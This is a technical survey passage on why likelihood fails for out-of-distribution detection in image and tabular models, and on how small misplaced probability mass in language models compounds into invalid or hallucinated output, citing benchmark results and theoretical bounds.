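One explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions than images. Kim and colleagues extend the entropy decomposition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to show how dimension matters. If the features are independent, each adds to the gap in average log-likelihood between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of features $d$. The random spread of the log-likelihood grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. If the out-of-distribution data has the higher average, the two groups therefore separate further in the wrong order as $d$ increases.

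That explains why a reversal is so extreme in images, but not why tables escape it. In the Gaussian example where the unfamiliar data have half the standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.30 with one feature and already 0.02 with ten. Having few features doesn't put the ranking right. The group's own test on images shows the same limit. They reduced the images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on those:

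| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |

The reversal weakened but persisted even with 30 components. Conversely, on the widest table in ADBench, which has 1,555 features, the flow scores 0.875, above its average. A simpler explanation is that anomalies in tables tend to be more scattered than normal rows, while house numbers vary less than photographs. The study can't confirm this because the entropies of the real tables are unknown.

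The other explanation is that features in tables are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. As a rough measure, Kim and colleagues divide a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. The ratio is 0.4% for CIFAR-10 and at most 2% for the four image collections they list, compared with 39% to 81% for four example tables. They also report that 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower had a ratio below one half. This is weak evidence without the figure for the other 19 tables, which might be just as high.

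A side experiment tests more directly whether learned densities are wrong. The group trained flows on 10,000 points from a Gaussian and tested them on a second Gaussian with the same shape but a different mean. The two have equal entropy, so a correct density must give points from the training distribution a higher average log-density. Yet NICE's AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands, so its learned density must have been wrong. When the group swapped the roles of the two Gaussians, the AUROC was close to 1 in most cases. The failure also disappeared when the group replaced the network's ReLU-like activation functions with a hyperbolic tangent. The group didn't see this effect in real data.

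### Features instead of pixels

*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes how ADBench also includes ten image and text collections, stored as features from pretrained networks such as ResNet for images and Transformer encoders for text. On nine of the ten, the NICE flow beat all six deep detectors that Kim and colleagues list for comparison. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features but 0.584 on SVHN features and 0.501 on film reviews. The other detectors also scored no higher than about 0.58 on SVHN, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice between density and support.

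These results don't show that using features prevents the well-known reversal, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihood to SVHN, because the anomalies in each task come from the same dataset as the normal examples. The flow also works well on the CIFAR-10 features, which complicates the argument from correlation, because their intrinsic dimension is about 23 out of 512 (4.5%), a ratio much closer to that of raw images than to that of tabular data.

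Järve and colleagues tested density on learned representations across datasets, using a latent diffusion model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their density scores matched standard detectors, including on the closely related CIFAR-100. The scores were weaker on ImageNet-200, possibly because the study used the same size of density model for every dataset.

### Six scores from the same image models

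For images, Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow-matching model per dataset (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA) and used it to compute several scores. Only WAIC needed more networks, because it measures disagreement among five. Differences between the columns below, other than WAIC, therefore come from the score, not the density model.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Compression correction | WAIC | Noise-space test |
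|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |
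| Average | | 0.581 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.916 |

The compression correction assumes that the model saves more bits relative to PNG on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. For the model trained on portraits, an AUROC of 0.077 means the saving was nearly always larger on house numbers. Serrà and colleagues reported no results for models trained on portraits, so their tests could not have revealed this. Heng and colleagues applied the correction to diffusion models and found failures elsewhere. It scored 0.921 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the two datasets swapped, it scored only 0.080, while plain likelihood scored 0.990.

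WAIC fails because it relies on the five networks' log-likelihoods differing more for unfamiliar images, and their variance for house numbers largely overlapped with their variance for photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than the Glow models for which Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.00. If so, the high density at house numbers isn't due to chance differences between training runs, though it could still be a bias that the networks share.

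The noise-space test, which the group calls Signal in the Noise, checks whether the 3,072 numbers at an image's noise point look like independent Gaussian draws. It has four steps:

1. Run the flow backwards from the image to its noise point.
2. Compute the Anderson–Darling statistic, which sorts the 3,072 numbers and measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian.
3. Compute their power spectrum, which splits them into frequencies, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if a pattern repeats.
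4. Rank both statistics against those of held-out genuine images, and take the higher rank as the score.

A user can set the threshold without any unfamiliar images by choosing a false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With $n$ held-out images, the group proves that the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

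This guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. With 5,000 held-out images, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it only ensures a rate below about 20%, although the measured rates were close to the chosen ones.

The test had the best score on five of the six pairs and came within 0.003 of the best on the sixth. The test never uses the likelihood, so its success doesn't help to decide whether the likelihood is right. The comparison leaves out the combined rule of Kamkari and colleagues, which needs the full matrix of derivatives for each image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this too much computation for flow-matching models.

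### Corrupted photographs

Comparisons between collections change the subject, the camera and the processing all at once. CIFAR-10-C changes one thing at a time by applying 19 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. These are some of the AUROCs for the model trained on CIFAR-10, with all levels of severity pooled:

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise-space test |
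|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

As the entropy account predicts, plain likelihood detects added noise perfectly and ranks blurred or faded photographs as more normal than the originals. The photographs still show the same animals and vehicles, so a difference in subject can't be the cause. No score is best on every kind of change to the images. The noise-space test does worse than plain likelihood on three of the four kinds of added noise, worse than typicality and density of states on contrast, and worse than density of states on Gaussian blur.

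A support-style detector did little better than plain likelihood on this collection. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) used a diffusion model to reconstruct each picture, measured the perceptual difference from the original, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.632. The comparison is approximate because the networks differ. The low score is unsurprising, since a model that reconstructs photographs well may also reconstruct a slightly foggy one well.

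### Reconstruction and diffusion paths

Reconstruction has a clearer lead over plain likelihood when the unfamiliar images come from a different collection. Heng and colleagues compared detectors over twelve pairs of image collections. The likelihood of a diffusion model averaged 0.689. A detector that adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it averaged 0.746, and one that hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in averaged 0.865. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a lower average for likelihood (0.584) than for the two reconstruction methods (0.817 and 0.771), over a slightly different set of twelve pairs. Support-style detectors therefore do better than raw likelihood on images, although they did worse on tables.

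Heng and colleagues' own detector, DiffPath, can use a diffusion model that was not trained on the familiar data. It follows the path along which the model carries an image to noise, and measures how fast the path changes and how much it bends. It then fits a simple density to six such numbers computed from the familiar images. A network trained only on CelebA portraits averaged 0.931 over the twelve pairs, and one trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.850, while an untrained network scored 0.501. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the portrait network reached 0.910, although it was trained on neither collection. Much of the information that separates these collections must therefore lie in general image statistics, which any trained image model picks up, rather than in an accurate density for one of them.

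Shoushtari and colleagues' EigenScore measures how uncertain a diffusion model is when it removes noise, using the few directions in which the possible clean images vary most. It had the best average of the detectors they compared, at 0.869. They claim that this uncertainty, unlike most other scores, must be higher on average for unfamiliar images. Their proof shows only that a denoiser trained on photographs makes larger errors on house numbers than one trained on house numbers would. Detection requires the photograph denoiser to make larger errors on house numbers than on photographs, which the proof doesn't establish. A plain image can be easy to denoise even for a network that has never seen one like it. EigenScore's results on house numbers are uneven, at 0.825 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.683 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

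In a test on speech, measuring scores relative to an alternative improved some of them but not all. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a public text-to-speech model to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children reading English. The likelihood of each sound gave an AUROC of 0.641, and comparing it with the likelihood under a second condition raised this to 0.668. The same kind of comparison raised the AUROC for a measure of how straight the flow's path is from 0.516 to 0.738, but lowered it for a typicality score from 0.578 to 0.391. A detector built on speech recognition had a much higher AUROC than any of these, 0.915.

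In the same study, the Gaussian density of the recovered noise was close to useless, at 0.545. This is consistent with the results of the noise-space test on images, because the Gaussian density depends only on the length of the noise vector, while the test also checks for patterns within it. Cao and colleagues did not check for such patterns.

### How benchmarks mislead

Heng and colleagues found that how images are resized can decide the result. Their ImageNet network takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs are half that size and blur when enlarged, while CelebA portraits are larger and stay sharp when reduced. DiffPath separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.999. When the group first reduced the portraits to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both datasets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502, because the detector had been recognising blur. The same mistake affected seven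 of their twelve dataset pairs, and correcting it lowered the average AUROC from 0.942 to 0.850. Bomatter and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing the portraits to the size of the other images.

Uneven resizing may also have affected other results. In Shoushtari and colleagues' tests, DiffPath scored 0.554 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 but 0.993 against TinyImageNet, which also shows everyday subjects but whose original images are 64 by 64 pixels. Uneven resizing would produce such a jump, so the higher score counts as evidence that DiffPath recognises unfamiliar objects only if resizing is ruled out as the cause.

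Even on one pair of collections, published scores for the same method can differ by more than most new methods claim to gain. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| Detector | Heng and colleagues | Shoushtari and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (diffusion or flow matching) | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.332 |
| Typicality | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.790 |
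| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.752 | 0.802 |
| Adding and removing noise | 0.390 | 0.944 | – |
| DiffPath, trained on CelebA | 0.910 | 0.729 | – |

Some of the spread comes from the underlying models, since the first column's figures for WAIC, typicality and density of states are older results for Glow. This can't fully explain the last two rows, where both groups ran diffusion models. Depending on which column they saw, a reader could conclude that reconstruction fails on house numbers or that it is the best method available. A claim that one detector beats another is therefore much more reliable when a single group has run both on the same images.

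The choice of dataset pairs matters at least as much. In Bomatter and colleagues' table, plain likelihood already scores 0.98 or more on both pairs with SVHN as the familiar data, so a correction can do visible harm there but has almost no room to improve the score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, any score that stops favouring simple images does better. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of unfamiliar data affected results more than the choice of detector, though they mainly studied image classification. Some benchmarks were trivial, and others contained images that were practically undetectable. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a research collection of 3.1 million images, adds that the CIFAR and MNIST collections suffer from low resolution, limited variety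 and contamination. Contamination is a particular problem for the dispute over density, because a detector that correctly accepts a familiar object in the "unfamiliar" set is marked wrong.

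## Does misplaced mass matter when a model generates? Evidence from language

A region with very high density but almost no mass can make a detector fail, yet a generator almost never samples from it. In text generation, however, a little misplaced mass at each step adds up to a lot over a whole document.

### How small errors add up

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a short chunk of characters. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a positive probability, and a sampler draws one of them. Suppose 0.1% of the mass at each step lies on bad tokens, meaning ones that no genuine text could contain at that point. The chance that a text of 500 tokens avoids them all is

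$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

so about 39% of texts contain at least one. To spoil only 1% of texts, the bad tokens must share less than 0.002% of the mass at each step.

The training loss hardly reflects this. If the model is otherwise perfect, the bad tokens raise the loss by 0.001 nats per token, or 0.5 nats for the whole text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, would rise from 20 to 20.02. As with images, the loss penalizes misplaced mass only slightly, but here that mass spoils more than a third of the samples.

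Researchers rarely know the exact support of a text source, but tokenisation is an exception. A fixed procedure converts each text into tokens, so only one of the many token sequences that spell a text can occur in the training data. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "the", so the word never appears in training as "t" followed by "he". In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that removing every impossible sequence from a model's distribution and renormalising improves the fit by exactly $-\log_2 Z$ bits per text, where $Z$ is the model's original probability mass on possible sequences.

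For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gain was 1.4 bits, which makes $Z$ about 0.38. Roughly 62% of the texts sampled from this model therefore contain a token sequence that cannot occur in training. The model's average loss on a set of news sentences was 161.5 bits, so misplacing most of its mass raised its loss by less than 1%. The one-billion-parameter model did about as badly. How much misplaced mass matters depends on which sequences receive it, and here a reader would notice nothing because the samples still decode to ordinary text.

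### Languages with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, looked for misplaced mass by building artificial languages whose true probabilities they could compute. They trained a GPT-2-medium network on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output distribution as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it and compared the true and learned log probabilities of 500,000 fresh sentences.

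The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the average shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language to the model, which is positive for any imperfect model. But the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, and the models did not offset it by overestimating common ones.

The group looked for the missing probability mass by applying up to 30 random edits to each test sentence (swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens), which produced 15 million strings. After a few edits, the model's estimates were about right. After more, it gave the strings a higher probability than they had in the language. It also overestimated the probability of most strings of randomly chosen tokens. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million lowered GPT-2-medium's perplexity from 25.4 to 21.6, but the underestimation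 levelled off before reaching zero. The underestimation was worse for languages with lower entropy.

This result is dated and covers only small networks and single sentences. The artificial language also gives every string a positive probability, so none of the overestimated strings lay outside its support. But the learners had the same architecture as the model that defined the language, which should have made the task easier than learning real text.

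### Do larger models drift less?

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of a model's predictions as it generates text with its log loss on human text. The two are equal for a perfect model. Over 1,024 tokens, the loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy per token of generated text kept rising. In their explanation, once an odd token enters the context, the context resembles nothing in training and later predictions get worse.

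The gap narrowed slowly as models grew. For the newer model families, the gap on stories and encyclopedia text shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large had a gap only about 26% smaller. On code the power was about −0.35, so the same increase in size reduced the gap by about 55%.

A simple model predicts this difference. Suppose a text derails whenever the model emits an item that it saw only once in training, and the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. With $m$ training examples, the chance of emitting such an item at each step is proportional to

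$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so more data barely helps, because it keeps adding new rare items. For code $\alpha$ is about 1.5, and a thousand times as much data cuts the chance tenfold. The predictions are close to the measured powers, but three datasets are weak evidence for a law.

All this concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

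### Probability and grammaticality

Discarding all text below a probability threshold can't separate good sentences from bad ones if sentences can be any length. At most $1/c$ strings can have a probability of $c$ or more, so if an ungrammatical string has probability $c$, all but a finite number of grammatical sentences are less probable than that string.

Practical tests give only somewhat better results. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to score grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five collections. No score based on probability separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.75. But when the sentences came in matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time.

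The group's explanation is that a string's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The two strings in a matched pair have nearly the same message, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

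Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, varied the kind of oddity instead. They changed "cold water" in "a glass of cold water" to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (strange but possible) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). All eight models gave "cold laptops" a lower probability than "water cold". For seven of them, "cold tears" and "water cold" did not differ significantly, and the eighth gave "cold tears" the lower probability. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability differences alone can't reveal grammatical knowledge. The results also fit the account of Hu and colleagues, since these pairs change the message.

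The networks do seem to hold the missing information. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged a network's internal representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the difference between the averages as a classifier. They fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on 67 other sets of sentences. Success on a set required an accuracy only five points above that of a classifier fitted to shuffled labels. The classifier met this standard on 13% of the sets with the smallest of their 25 models and on 94% with a 14-billion-parameter model.

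They then refitted the classifier to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had tracked only probability, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. Similarly, Glow's total likelihood obscured information that one part of the model contained.

None of these tests measures how often a model *generates* an ungrammatical sentence, because researchers supplied the sentences.

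### Querying validity

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the learner an oracle that labels any output as valid or invalid, because training examples contain no labelled mistakes. For mathematical formulas, the oracle could be the program that typesets them. The learner aims for a distribution that almost never generates an invalid output (probability at most $\varepsilon_2$) and whose loss is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best fully valid distribution in some family $Q$. The loss is capped at $M$, so giving a genuine example zero probability adds only a finite loss.

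If the learner must return a member of $Q$, it can need exponentially many queries. Suppose each distribution in $Q$ outputs 0 half the time and some other number $i$ the rest, and only one value of $i$ is valid. The learner must search the whole range to find it. But if the training data are all zeros, a distribution outside $Q$ that always outputs 0 is perfect and requires no search.

Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a general method:

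1. Find the member of $Q$ that best fits the examples and gives no mass to any output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw samples from it and query the oracle about each one.
3. If all are valid, return this distribution. Otherwise, add the invalid samples to the list and start again.
4. If no distribution passes after a number of rounds proportional to $M/\varepsilon_1$, pick one round at random. Sample from its distribution, but keep only outputs that some later round's distribution could also have produced, and replace the rest with a known valid output.

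The last step works because the later distributions had to avoid every mistake found so far. Had one of them shared a sizeable invalid region with the chosen distribution, the earlier samples would probably have landed there and ruled it out. The number of queries grows in proportion to

$$\frac{M^2 \log|Q|}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}$$

so halving the permitted rate of invalid outputs doubles the queries.

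The queries go to the model's own samples, like the negative samples in energy-based training. Relying on samples suits generation, though it was a weakness for detection because samples miss regions with high density and little mass. The method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, because they give every string a positive probability. None of them therefore satisfies step 1, and the filter in step 4 would let everything through.

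Another line of theory requires only valid output and ignores frequencies. In "generation in the limit", an algorithm sees a stream of example strings and must eventually produce only valid new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that allowing infinitely many errors makes more collections of languages learnable, even if the errors' share of the output must shrink to zero. This helps only with uncountable collections, because countable ones were already learnable with finitely many errors.

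### From classification errors to generation errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. Divide the plausible outputs into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. Then set up a classification test in which half of the examples come from the training distribution $p$ and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. Use the model $\hat p$ as the classifier, calling an output valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

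$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of outputs above the threshold. The classifier is wrong about valid outputs outside $A$ and errors inside it, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{outside } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

The model gives each error inside $A$ a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most the model's mass on those errors. The first term is within $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ of the model's mass outside $A$. That mass is the probability the model puts on the remaining errors and on at most $|V|$ valid outputs, each of which has probability at most $1/|E|$. Adding the two estimates gives the bound.

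The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures calibration at a single threshold. Maximum likelihood tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities in $A$ up or down would lower the loss. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large. Further training of the base model can also break calibration, so the bound doesn't imply that a finished assistant must make errors. The bound assumes error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect real data to lead to more errors.

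For facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the sample grows, so the guaranteed rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Facts seen once also derail the simplified model of Cao, Valiant and Liang.

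A model can also make errors because it is too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use a pronoun at the start of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both pronouns are equally common, it is wrong at least half of the time.

The classifier in this argument is Bishop's rule, with uniformly drawn errors as its implicit alternative. If density is bad at detecting those errors, a calibrated model must generate errors. The argument does not extend to house numbers, because a uniformly drawn non-photograph is almost always noise, which density detects easily, so the bound is very weak. The bound is informative in language only because $E$ contains plausible falsehoods and excludes gibberish. Those falsehoods lie outside the support but close to the training data, so they are hardly a far-region problem.

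### Truncated sampling as an estimate of the support

Developers usually handle bad tokens during sampling. Truncated sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and renormalises the rest. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches $p$.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, interpret this as an attempt to recover the support. They write the model's prediction in a given context as a mixture,

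$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is nearly uniform. Maximum likelihood encourages a component like $Q$, since giving zero probability to a word that then occurs costs an infinite loss. If $Q$ is nearly uniform, no impossible word can get more than a tiny probability, and any word well above that level must belong to the support.

By this standard, top-$p$ discards too much. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so with $p = 0.95$ every other word goes, including "was". Hewitt and colleagues propose keeping each word whose probability exceeds

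$$\eta = \min\!\big(\epsilon,\; \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\big)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the prediction and $\epsilon$ is around 0.0009. In a predictable context, the threshold is $\epsilon$ itself. After a word like "The", if the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 10,000 words, it drops to 0.000003. This assumes that uncertain predictions contain less smoothing, which the group considers its most tenuous assumption.

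Truncation errors also compound. If truncation removes 1% of the genuine probability at each step, the model can still generate only 0.7% of genuine 500-token texts. The rest get probability zero, so the truncated model's loss on human text is infinite. Tokenisation is an easier case, because a program can check exactly which token sequences are possible. Vieira and colleagues prove that removing the others never worsens the fit.

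Good truncated samples also hide the misplaced mass that remains in the underlying model, and they can be false. Suppose a model hasn't learned someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each written as one token. Every date gets 0.27%, far above the threshold, so truncation keeps all 364 wrong ones. Although truncation can remove gibberish, it can't remove a plausible mistake that is as probable as the truth.

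Cao, Valiant and Liang prove that a procedure can, in principle, stop the drift in entropy without raising the loss on human text. It adjusts each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that might follow it. The procedure needs an accurate predictor of that future entropy, and they call it impractical.

### Perplexity and ratios for unfamiliar text

The grammaticality results show why perplexity, the obvious score for detecting out-of-distribution text, is misleading. Perplexity rises with rare words and unusual messages as well as with a change of source, so a routine sentence from a different source can have lower perplexity than a specialised sentence from the training source.

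The usual remedy is a likelihood ratio. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* divides the likelihood under a model fine-tuned on the familiar text by the likelihood under the base model it started from. Both find rare words and odd messages improbable, so much of that effect cancels. The base model has also read widely enough to fit many kinds of unfamiliar text, which a good alternative must do. These invented figures for a model fine-tuned on medical questions show the effect:

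| Text | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, fine-tuned | Log ratio, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a rare drug | 55 | 25 | +0.8 |
| Question about the weather | 7 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Drug question with its words scrambled | 1,097 | 493 | +0.8 |

The weather question has the lowest perplexity of the three under the fine-tuned model, so by that measure it looks the most normal. The ratio correctly flags it but misses the scrambled question. The model learned about medicine during fine-tuning, but both models had already learned English word order, so the penalty for breaking it cancels too. A detector needs both perplexity and the ratio to catch both kinds of input.

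Cruder ratios don't solve the grammar problem either. Hu and colleagues also tried ratios to a uniform distribution over tokens and to one based only on how common each token is, and neither score exceeded 0.75. Averaging over a sentence's length helped somewhat, but correcting for common words doesn't remove the probability of the message from the score. They did not test the ratio of a fine-tuned model to its base, but it would probably do no better at this task because the two models have learned nearly the same grammar.
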